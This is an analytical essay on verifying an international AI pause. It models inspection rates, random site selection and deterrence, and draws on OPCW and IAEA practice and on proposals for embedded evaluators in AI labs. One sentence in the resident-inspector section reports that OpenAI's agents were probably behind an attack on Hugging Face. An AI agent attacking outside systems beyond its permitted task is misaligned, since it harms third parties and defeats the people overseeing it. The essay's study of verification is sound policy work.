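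The threat to race also fails if racing is too dangerous. Gan's simulation of the full scenario gives a race an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, double the figure in his main example. At that risk, a betrayed leader would rather keep waiting than race, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research during the pause, and the agreement can then last until month 10.4. If a race carries a 28 per cent risk, the threat is credible at once, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement fails within days.

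### The lower and upper limits on monitoring

Gan measures monitoring by the number of findings a month, m, that it would produce if a violation were under way. Findings arrive at random, so the chance of at least one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A country that advances secretly gets 1.0 if exposed in time and 3.2 otherwise. To make this no better than the 2.5 from complying, the chance of escaping, e^(−mw), must be at most 1.5 / 2.2, or about 0.68. That requires

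m ≥ 0.383 / w.

In the running example, G is 0.7 (3.2 − 2.5) and L is 1.5 (2.5 − 1.0). The chance of detection must still reach G / (G + L), which is 0.32, but detection now has to come within the window. With a 12-month window, deterrence requires a rate of 0.0319 findings a month, which means an average wait of about 31 months for a finding.

The upper limit is the amount of monitoring at which its burden cancels out the benefit of cooperation. Each country's payoff is 1.5 higher under cooperation than in a race, and each unit of monitoring lowers that payoff by 27. Neither country will therefore accept more than 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556, findings a month. An agreement can work only if deterrence requires less monitoring than this.

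It starts below the limit and then rises. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and Gan assumes this doubles their computing power every six months. A follower that cheats later therefore has more chips and catches up faster, even though the gap between the two countries' systems has not changed.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed a month | Value of cooperation after paying for monitoring |
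|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The two limits meet 18.9 months into the pause, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. After that, inspectors could still deter a violation, but both countries would rather race (a payoff of 1.0) than accept the inspections. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium before month 18.9, so the result shows only that cooperation is possible.

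Plan A's pause is supposed to last 60 months, compared with 36 in Gan's example. In that example, cooperation is possible through month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If restarting takes two months, cooperation is possible only through month 10.9. If both sides commit to the same safety research and inspectors verify it, cooperation is possible through month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both.

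Slower growth in computing power would also help. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement prefers a version of the plan that restricts the supply of chips and lets algorithms keep improving slowly. Gan's model supports restricting chips, but better algorithms would shorten the window too.

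Agreements between near equals are harder. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, more than either country would accept. If the two are also equal in capability, no agreement is possible at the assumed cost of monitoring when six months of full-speed progress gives a cheater a decisive lead. If a decisive lead takes 12 months, cooperation can last until month 12.4.

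### What deterrence leaves open

A country that complies because of the 32 per cent chance of exposure would escape exposure 68 per cent of the time if it cheated anyway. That does not matter as long as both governments have the payoffs in the model and calculate correctly. But a government may misjudge its gains, and an agreement that relies on exact deterrence gives little protection if it does.

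Holding a secret advance's chance of success to 10 per cent takes ln(10) / 12, or 0.192, findings a month, about six times as many. Monitoring at that rate would reduce each country's payoff by 5.2, when a pause is worth only 2.5 before monitoring. The most monitoring that both countries would accept at the start leaves a secret advance with a 51 per cent chance of success. The loss from monitoring would have to fall by about 70 per cent before the countries would accept enough to reach the 10 per cent target.

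Since Gan counts findings, the number of visits required is m divided by the detection probability, d. If inspectors know which site to watch and d is 0.8, 0.0319 findings a month requires one visit every 25 months. If the violation could be at any of 20 declared sites and inspectors pick one at random for each visit, the chance that a visit exposes it falls to 0.04. Deterrence then requires 0.8 visits a month at the start and 1.7 by month 24, while the 10 per cent target requires 4.8 a month from the start. If the violation is somewhere inspectors don't know about, visits to declared sites won't find it, and the findings have to come from intelligence or whistleblowers.

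### Gan's assumptions

The dates depend on inputs that Gan chose. He writes that no evidence guides the values he assigns to survival and control. He also chose the catastrophe probabilities, the cost of monitoring and a fixed 12-month window for a secret advance by the leader. If that window shrinks as well, the end of the agreement could move from month 18.9 to month 12.4. The follower's lag and catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project. In the model, findings are always true and both sides see them. In the main example, the response is also immediate.

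The most doubtful assumption is that a follower wins its prize by passing the paused leader. In Gan's simulation, a follower that starts cheating on the first day passes the leader, but the leader still reaches the final level of capability first if it restarts on schedule after 36 months. Passing the leader is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example for attacking or coercing the leader. A secret advance gains the follower much less if only the final level matters.

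The model also fits Plan A imperfectly, because Gan's pause begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, whereas Plan A's begins when AI has reached the level of top human experts. His finding that growing computing power shortens the window does not depend on the invented payoffs. Doubling the assumed 18 months of full-speed progress moves the main date only from month 18.9 to 19.1.

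### What inspectors may learn

The cost of 27 covers only resources such as staff and equipment. Coe and Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the main obstacle to arms control is the security risk of being monitored. A state has to reveal enough about its weapons to convince its rival that it is complying, but the same information may help the rival attack it. If no level of openness is both convincing and safe, the two sides may prefer an arms race.

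*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies this argument and related work by Vaynman and Volpe to AI. Vaynman and Volpe argue that inspectors have to see more when permitted and forbidden uses of a technology look alike, and are more likely to see something sensitive when the technology is closely tied to a state's other activities. AI has both problems, because the same chips can train a medical model or a model that designs weapons, and the same data centre may serve hospitals and an army. *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but that control of superintelligence could succeed without an ideal balance between openness and security. The argument depends on how much states fear the race, since a government that expects a race to be ruinous will accept more exposure to avoid it.

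In Gan's game, each country gains 1.5 from the agreement, and monitoring at the start takes up 0.86 of that. A country would therefore still join if exposing its secrets to inspectors reduced its gain by up to another 0.64. A loss of 0.3 from exposure would bring the end of the agreement forward from month 18.9 to about month 12. The leader probably has more secrets to lose, so its fear of exposure may set the upper limit on inspection, while the follower's short catch-up time may set the lower limit.

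Model weights are the most valuable thing in an AI data centre. Frontier weights take hundreds of millions of dollars of investment to produce, according to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, and an attacker with access can send them out over the main network, the management network or a covert channel. Attackers can also infer secrets such as encryption keys from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions, and today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against this. This complicates verification, because power monitoring is one of the few methods ready to use. A coarse meter for the whole building should reveal little, but one precise enough to identify the work on each chip might reveal much more.

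Theft of the leader's weights would also damage the agreement. The follower would catch up immediately, and any secret progress would then put it ahead. Its catch-up time would therefore be zero, and by Gan's main measure no amount of monitoring would deter it.

Algorithms are harder to protect than weights during an inspection, because an inspector who reads the training code can remember a good idea. Plan A avoids the problem by making research open, which leaves inspectors fewer secrets to steal. But openness also helps the follower catch up. Gan finds that halving the rate at which the follower absorbs the leader's ideas would lengthen its catch-up time from 12 months to about 15, and faster absorption would shorten it. Another participant in the discussion of Plan A raised a similar problem with a proposal to place Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories. Once both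 governments knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could run it in secret.

### Ways to reveal less

Negotiators can reduce how much an inspection exposes through managed access, in which inspectors enter a site but the host may cover equipment, switch off screens and limit where they go. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows this in challenge inspections. Inspectors counting chips don't need to see model weights or code, so verifying a limit on chips requires much less exposure than verifying a ban on certain kinds of research.

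Privacy-preserving checks could go further if a secure area on a chip checked training records as well as running safety tests. It would report only whether the run followed the rules, and the weights would never leave the building. This is a good reply to Coe and Vaynman in principle, but both sides would have to trust the hardware. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that securing model weights against the most capable states could take many years. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends building a fully verifiable data centre and funding research on verification, which suggests that much of this work remains to be done.

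Less intrusive inspection may also be less effective. If covering equipment lowers d from 0.8 to 0.4, inspectors need twice as many visits to find the same number of violations. Covering the equipment is still worthwhile if each visit then exposes less than half as much. Resident inspectors, who stay at a site permanently, could find violations sooner, but the host would have to protect its secrets every day instead of for a few hours.

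IFP also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor AI computing without the other side's help. This needs no consent, so the upper limit on inspection does not apply. A government that finds a violation this way can restart its own programme without convincing anyone else. But if its intelligence is wrong, the government will end an agreement that both sides were keeping.

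## What can be said about visit rates without knowing the payoffs

An inspectorate that cannot estimate the gain (G) or the loss (L) cannot calculate how many visits would deter a violation. However, the best times and places for the visits it can make often do not depend on either value.

### One visit in a year

In a small example from Avenhaus and Krieger, inspectors check a plant thoroughly at the end of each year and find any violation. They also make one unannounced visit during the year, after three, six or nine months, and find any violation that has already begun. The operator plans its year in advance and wants its violation to last as long as possible. It will start at the beginning of the year or just after one of the three dates, since any other start only shortens the violation.

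The table gives the length of the violation in quarters of a year. The last column is the average if the inspectors choose the three dates with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6.

| Start of violation | Visit after 3 months | Visit after 6 months | Visit after 9 months | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning of the year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 11/6 |
| Just after the first date | 3 | 1 | 2 | 11/6 |
| Just after the second date | 2 | 2 | 1 | 11/6 |
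| Just after the third date | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Whatever the operator does, its violation lasts no more than 11/6 quarters on average, or five and a half months. No other schedule does better, because the operator can guarantee an average of 11/6 by choosing the first three start dates with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. The calculation uses only dates, so the inspectors can follow this schedule without knowing what a violation is worth. But if they always came in the middle of the year, or chose the three dates with equal probability, the operator could make the violation last two quarters, only half a month longer.

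Whether a schedule deters violations depends on the payoffs. Suppose an operator that violates gains g in each quarter until the inspectors find the violation, and then incurs a sanction S. Under the best schedule, a violation is worth 11/6 × g − S on average, and complying is worth zero. The operator therefore complies only if the sanction is more than 11/6 times the gain per quarter.

More visits lower that requirement. With no visits, the sanction has to exceed 4g. With two visits, the inspectors should choose each of the three pairs of dates with probability 1/3, and the sanction has to exceed 4/3 × g. With a visit on every date, it has to exceed g. If the sanction is 1.5 times the gain per quarter, a single visit can't deter the operator, however it is timed, but two visits chosen this way can. The inspectorate therefore needs to know the payoffs to choose the number of visits, but not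 to choose the dates once it has fixed that number.

### The cone of deterrence

When the sanction is large enough, many schedules deter violations. If S is twice g, the inspectors can always come in the middle of the year, choose among all three dates with equal probability, or toss a coin between the first two. In each case, the operator can at best break even by violating. Any mixture of these schedules also works, and the mixtures form a triangle on a graph of the first date's probability against the second's.

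As the sanction falls relative to the gain, the triangle shrinks. At 1.9 times g, always visiting in the middle of the year no longer deters violations, because a two-quarter violation leaves the operator 0.1g ahead. At 11/6 times g, only one point is left, the schedule of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. Stacking the triangles in order of the sanction produces a cone standing on its tip, which the game theorist Marc Kilgour called the cone of deterrence in 1992.

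The tip of the cone lies inside every triangle above it, so 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 is a payoff-free schedule. It deters the operator whenever any schedule with one visit can, and otherwise keeps the violation as short as possible. The inspectors don't need to know whether deterrence is possible to use it.

### Where payoff-free schedules fail

The schedule does depend on d, the probability that a visit detects a violation. If d is 0.8 instead of 1, the inspectors should choose the first date with probability 5/12 and the second with probability 7/12, and never use the third. The violation then lasts about 2.07 quarters on average. If they kept the old probabilities, a violation that started at the beginning of the year would last 2.27 quarters on average. An inspectorate can measure d, so this dependence is not a serious problem.

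The result also depends on whether the operator can react to the visit. With visit probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, an operator that waits for the visit and then starts gets an average of 13/6 quarters, compared with at most 11/6 if it plans ahead. With equal probabilities, it gets at most two quarters on average whether or not it can react.

The answer changes again if other states can only undo a violation within a quarter of its start. The violation's average length then no longer matters, and the inspectors should maximise the chance of a visit before that deadline. If the operator again plans in advance, this chance is only 1/6 under the original schedule for a violation that starts just after the second date, while with equal probabilities it is 1/3 for each of the first three starts. So equal probabilities look like the safer choice when visits are reliable but inspectors are unsure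 about the operator's reactions or the deadline, although they make the average violation half a month longer in the original problem.

None of these changes requires knowing the payoffs, but false alarms can make that necessary. In three of the games with two or more visits that Avenhaus and Krieger list, one schedule works for all payoffs only if the inspectors never accuse a compliant operator. For example, suppose inspectors visit an operator twice a year, and the operator decides after each visit whether to start a violation. Without false alarms, the inspectors should visit after four and eight months. A violation then lasts four months whenever it starts, so it does not matter if the operator knows the dates.

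If visits can produce false alarms, an operator that waits for one to pass before violating risks a false accusation. Waiting becomes less attractive than violating at once, so the inspectors have to come earlier. How much earlier depends on the operator's loss from a false alarm relative to its gain from violating. With a false alarm rate of 5 per cent and a loss equal to half a year's gain, both visits come only nine days earlier. But if false alarms were frequent and the loss from each were large, the same calculation would put the first visit before the start of the year, which is one of the failures that Avenhaus and Krieger describe.

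A visit schedule can also depend only partly on the payoffs. In von Stengel's game, the inspected party may violate several times, with a different reward for each success. For example, a thief of nuclear material might most value the theft that completes a bomb. The inspector's schedule doesn't depend on these rewards or on whether earlier thefts succeeded, which the inspector would not know anyway. The schedule does depend on the ratio of the penalty to the reward, which von Stengel assumes is the same for every violation, but the effect is modest. If the inspector can make one visit in 12 months, raising the ratio from 1 to 4 lowers the chance of a visit in the first month from 1/13 to 1/16.

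### Spreading visits over sites

The same approach works for choosing which sites to visit. Suppose an inspectorate can make ten visits a month to 20 sites where a violation would be worth the same. If it draws ten different sites at random each month, the visit rate (p) is 0.5 at every site, and with d at 0.8 a violation has a 0.4 chance of being detected. Any uneven spread of the visits leaves some site with a lower chance, and a violator who knew the pattern would choose that site, so the equal draw is best whatever G and L are. If G is 4 and L is 6, ten visits a month is also exactly the number at which a violator no longer expects to gain.

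A known rotation takes as many visits as a random schedule but protects far less. If inspectors visit sites 1 to 10 in odd months and sites 11 to 20 in even months, the operators of half the sites know each month that they won't be visited. Rotation still catches a violation that lasts longer than a month, such as the construction of a secret production line, but an operator can easily complete a week-long training run during a month without visits.

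The chance of detection also depends on how the inspectorate draws the sites. If it picks a site at random for each of the ten visits separately, some sites receive two visits and others none, and the chance of detection at each site falls from 0.4 to about 0.34. The operators also should not learn in advance which sites were drawn. Avenhaus and Krieger point out that a state may know from its agreement how many visits to expect in total without knowing how many each plant will get.

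Sites where a violation is worth more need more visits. Suppose that a violation is worth 2 at 15 of the sites and 9 at the other five, with L still at 6. The 15 sites then need a visit rate of about 0.31 and the other five need 0.75, which takes 8.4 visits a month in total. Ten visits spread equally across all the sites would not deter violations at those five.

To divide the visits this way, the inspectorate needs some idea of how the gains compare, but not an accurate estimate of their size. If every gain is twice as large as it assumed, it needs 12.2 visits, 44 per cent more than planned, but the share that should go to the five larger sites falls only from 44 to 38 per cent. It can often rank sites by something visible, such as the number of chips in a data centre, though it should expect violators to look for sites that the ranking undervalues.

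Visits must also be divided between countries. *Deterrence, technology, and the sensible distribution of arms control verification resources* (2011) treats this as a game with many players, mainly for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and focuses on what conditions deter violations. The theory is less developed for several plants within one state, whose government may coordinate them. Avenhaus and Krieger report that, for visits on fixed dates, modellers had solved only a very special case with two plants, three dates and two visits that never miss a violation or raise a false alarm.

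### Undeclared sites

These calculations assume that the inspectors have a complete list of sites. The IAEA's list for Iraq was badly incomplete before 1991. Iraq was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, its main declared nuclear centre, where they could still account for all the reactor fuel in November 1990. After the Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, including a plant at Tarmiya that Iraq had never declared. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that routine inspections did not cover.

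More visits to the declared fuel would not have exposed this programme. Inspecting that fuel still served a purpose, because Iraq began a crash effort to make a bomb from it after invading Kuwait in August 1990. The war cut that effort short. The inspections therefore covered one route to a bomb that Iraq was willing to take, but left a second one open. In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that entitles inspectors to more information and to visits beyond the declared nuclear material.

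Visits to declared sites can deter only so much if the violator can also use a hidden one. Suppose that intelligence agencies or informants would expose a violation at the hidden site with probability 0.1 in a month. Each monthly visit to the 20 declared sites adds 0.04 to the chance of detection at any one of them, so with 2.5 visits a month that chance also reaches 0.1. Further visits add no deterrence, because the violator would use the hidden site instead. However many visits the inspectorate makes, a party complies only if it would lose at least nine times as much from being caught as it would gain from an undetected violation.

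The limit is less strict if hiding reduces the violator's gain. Suppose the gain falls from 4 to 2 because the violator has to build a second plant and work more slowly. Each additional visit, up to seven a month, then reduces what the violator can expect to gain. Beyond seven, the violator prefers the hidden site, where it expects to gain 1.2. Full deterrence would take ten visits to the declared sites and a 0.25 chance of finding the hidden one. An inspectorate that already makes seven visits should therefore spend any extra money on searching for the hidden site before it adds an eighth visit.

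For AI, Baker and colleagues separate the task of verifying that declared uses of computing power follow the rules from the task of verifying that there are no undeclared uses, in known or hidden data centres. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, are optimistic about finding hidden projects because a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. They propose to collect the companies' production and sales records, subtract the chips at declared sites, and check the remainder against satellite images and electricity use.

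This search is more promising than the one in Iraq, where nobody could have worked from a list of all the enrichment equipment ever made. But a gap in the accounts shows only that chips are missing, not where they are or how they are being used. Smuggling, breakage and poor records would leave gaps too, especially for chips sold before the accounting began, so a state that wanted to hide a project would have good reason to buy its chips before then.

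### Better visits or more visits

Since deterrence depends on the product pd, an inspectorate can reach the same chance of detection with many quick visits or fewer thorough ones. The cheapest option is the kind of visit with the lowest cost per unit of detection probability, c/d. For example, a visit that costs 1 and finds a violation with probability 0.8 is better value than one that costs 0.7 and finds it with probability 0.5. The inspectorate can make this comparison without knowing G or L. Reducing c/d also makes violations less frequent in the mixed equilibrium, where q = c / (dB). However, if G is so large that even constant visits of the kind with the lower c/d would not deter violations, only a higher d helps.

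Avenhaus and Krieger make a similar comparison for their store of nuclear fuel, where the operator breaks one of 100 seals. There are three possible dates, as in the earlier example, and the inspectors want to find the violation within two quarters on average. One visit is enough if they check 84 seals, which takes seven hours. With two visits they must check 50 seals each time, which takes 8 hours and 20 minutes in total, and with three visits they must check 46 each time, which takes 11 and a half hours in total. Travel adds to the advantage of the single visit, unless seven hours of checking forces the inspectors to stay overnight.

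The result changes if the operator has to break several seals. If it breaks five, checking 25 seals finds at least one broken seal with probability 0.77, and checking 50 raises this to 0.97. The second 25 seals take as long to check as the first but add much less to the probability. More visits with 25 seals each are therefore a better use of inspectors' time if travel and preparation take less than about six hours per visit. If they take longer, fewer visits with 50 seals each are better. An AI inspectorate would face the same choice when deciding how much of a developer's code to read on each visit. It would need to know how many traces a violation leaves, and a trial with planted violations could show this.

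### How inspectors choose chemical plants

The largest working example of random inspection under an arms control treaty is in the chemical industry. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires the OPCW to choose at random among plants that make Schedule 3 chemicals, which are dangerous but used commercially on a large scale. The OPCW weights the selection by fair geographical spread and by what it knows about each site. No site may receive more than two of these inspections a year, and inspectors must give at least 120 hours' notice.

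Each country also has an annual cap, which covers these plants and a larger group that makes other organic chemicals. A country can receive three inspections plus 5 per cent of its declared sites, up to 20 in total. A country with 20 sites can receive four inspections, or one for every five sites, while a country with 1,000 sites can receive 20, or one for every 50. If each inspection had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a violation, the average site in the country with 1,000 sites would face a 1.6 per cent chance of detection in a year. That would deter an operator only if it would lose about 60 times what it could gain.

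For the larger group of plants, the OPCW's *Methodology for the Selection of Other Chemical Production Facilities for Inspection* (2011) set out a more elaborate draw, which began in 2012. The OPCW scores each site by its number of plants, its output, its products and the time since any earlier inspection, then sorts each country's uninspected sites by score into three equal pools. It reserves 5 per cent of inspections for repeat visits. Of the rest, 85 per cent go to the highest-scoring pool, 10 per cent to the middle one and 5 per cent to the lowest. Of 127 inspections, the number carried out in 2011, 103 would go to the highest pool, 12 to the middle, 6 to the lowest and 6 to repeat visits.

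This is close to what follows from the model when sites differ and nobody knows the payoffs. The plants that would be most useful for making weapons receive most of the visits, but even the least useful ones have some chance of a visit. Repeat visits are a weak point, because a plant that has had its first inspection moves to a pool that receives only 6 visits a year. If that pool held 1,000 plants, each would have a 0.6 per cent chance of another visit that year. An operator planning a violation could wait until after the first inspection to start.

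The geographical weighting also has more to do with fairness than with deterrence. A country's weight rises with the square root of its number of plants, so a country with 400 plants in a pool has only 5.5 times the weight of a country with four. By this half of the calculation alone, a plant in the smaller country is about 18 times as likely to be visited as a plant in the larger one. States would probably not have accepted a draw that sent nearly all the inspectors to a few industrial countries, and an AI agreement with more than two members would face the same pressure.

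Budgets determine the total number of visits. The OPCW made 241 industry inspections a year before the COVID-19 pandemic. In November 2025 its members approved 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, although the 2027 budget was provisional (OPCW, 2025). The same decision called on 32 members to pay their overdue contributions. In *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), the Indian delegation urged a return to 241 inspections while welcoming a budget with no nominal growth. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026) also supported 241. That figure was the pre-pandemic number and was not derived from what a violator might gain.

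An AI inspectorate could copy the weighted draw but not the notice period, which it should avoid. A chemical plant may not be able to remove every trace of a forbidden product in five days, but a developer could stop a training run and move its files to another site in much less time.

### Resident inspectors and embedded evaluators

Some inspectors stay at a site instead of making visits. According to an official history by the US On-Site Inspection Agency, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty introduced continuous monitoring at factory gates to US–Soviet arms control. American inspectors lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors beside one at Magna in Utah. They could check any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile.

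Choussat and Khoja want something similar for AI, which they call whole-lab inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could enter offices and data centres, question staff, and read internal messages, code, work logs and records of computer use, but not change anything. AI agents would help them search the records. Choussat and Khoja think this could enforce detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research on their own, without new technology. They accept that the inspectors would learn trade secrets, but argue that states can already steal these fairly easily.

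The proposal solves one problem completely, since an operator cannot wait for resident inspectors to leave, but it does less for other problems. Choussat and Khoja compare the task to counting nuclear warheads by hand, but inspectors who read a work log have to judge what an experiment is for, which is much harder to agree on than a number of warheads. People with full access to records may also miss what is in them. OpenAI took a week after the attack on Hugging Face to conclude that its own agents were probably responsible, although it had a record of their messages.

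AI companies have begun to promise a domestic version, outside any treaty. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to admitting embedded evaluators from outside organisations, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this, according to ANI (*Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, September 2026).

The right measure for such evaluators is how soon they would notice a violation, not a visit rate, because p is always 1. In the running example, the chance of detection in a month has to reach 0.4, which evaluators achieve if they take about two months on average to notice. How much they can see also matters. If they have access to 80 per cent of a company's computing power, a violator will use the other 20 per cent, which then works like a hidden site. A developer that admits no evaluators when its rivals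 do works like a hidden site too.

Evaluators also have to be free to report what they find, and long postings can make them reluctant to do so. For that reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has limited how long its resident inspectors stay at one nuclear power plant. Occasional visits by a separate team, on randomly drawn dates, would check the residents as well as the company. A company could still end the arrangement, but outsiders would at least know that it had.

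### If no visit rate deters

This advice may seem worthless if the gain from a violation is so large that no number of visits deters it, because the violator will go ahead whether the inspectorate chooses its sites at random or in rotation.

The inspectorate should care, though, because a violation found in time does less harm. Suppose one violation is certain in the earlier example of 20 equal sites and ten visits. As in earlier examples, the inspector's side loses 12 if it misses the violation and 2 if it finds it. With a known rotation, the violator chooses a site that is not due for a visit, and the loss is 12. With a random draw, the chance of detection is 0.4 and the average loss is 8. The random draw therefore lowers the average loss by 4 without extra visits or any information about G and L.

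The objection is stronger against the visits themselves. If each visit costs 1, the inspectorate spends 10 to save 4 and would do better to make no visits. If the visits deter nothing, ten of them are worthwhile only when a missed violation causes a loss of more than 27. It is hard to judge whether covert frontier AI development would do that much harm, but governments on the inspector's side can assess their own losses without guessing at a rival's ambitions.

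Detecting a violation also helps only if other governments respond before the violator finishes. Otherwise, the random draw is no better than the rotation. A second examination to check for a false alarm uses up part of the time available to respond. An inspectorate that expects to detect violations rather than deter them should therefore arrange that examination, and the governments behind it should agree on their response, before the first visit.
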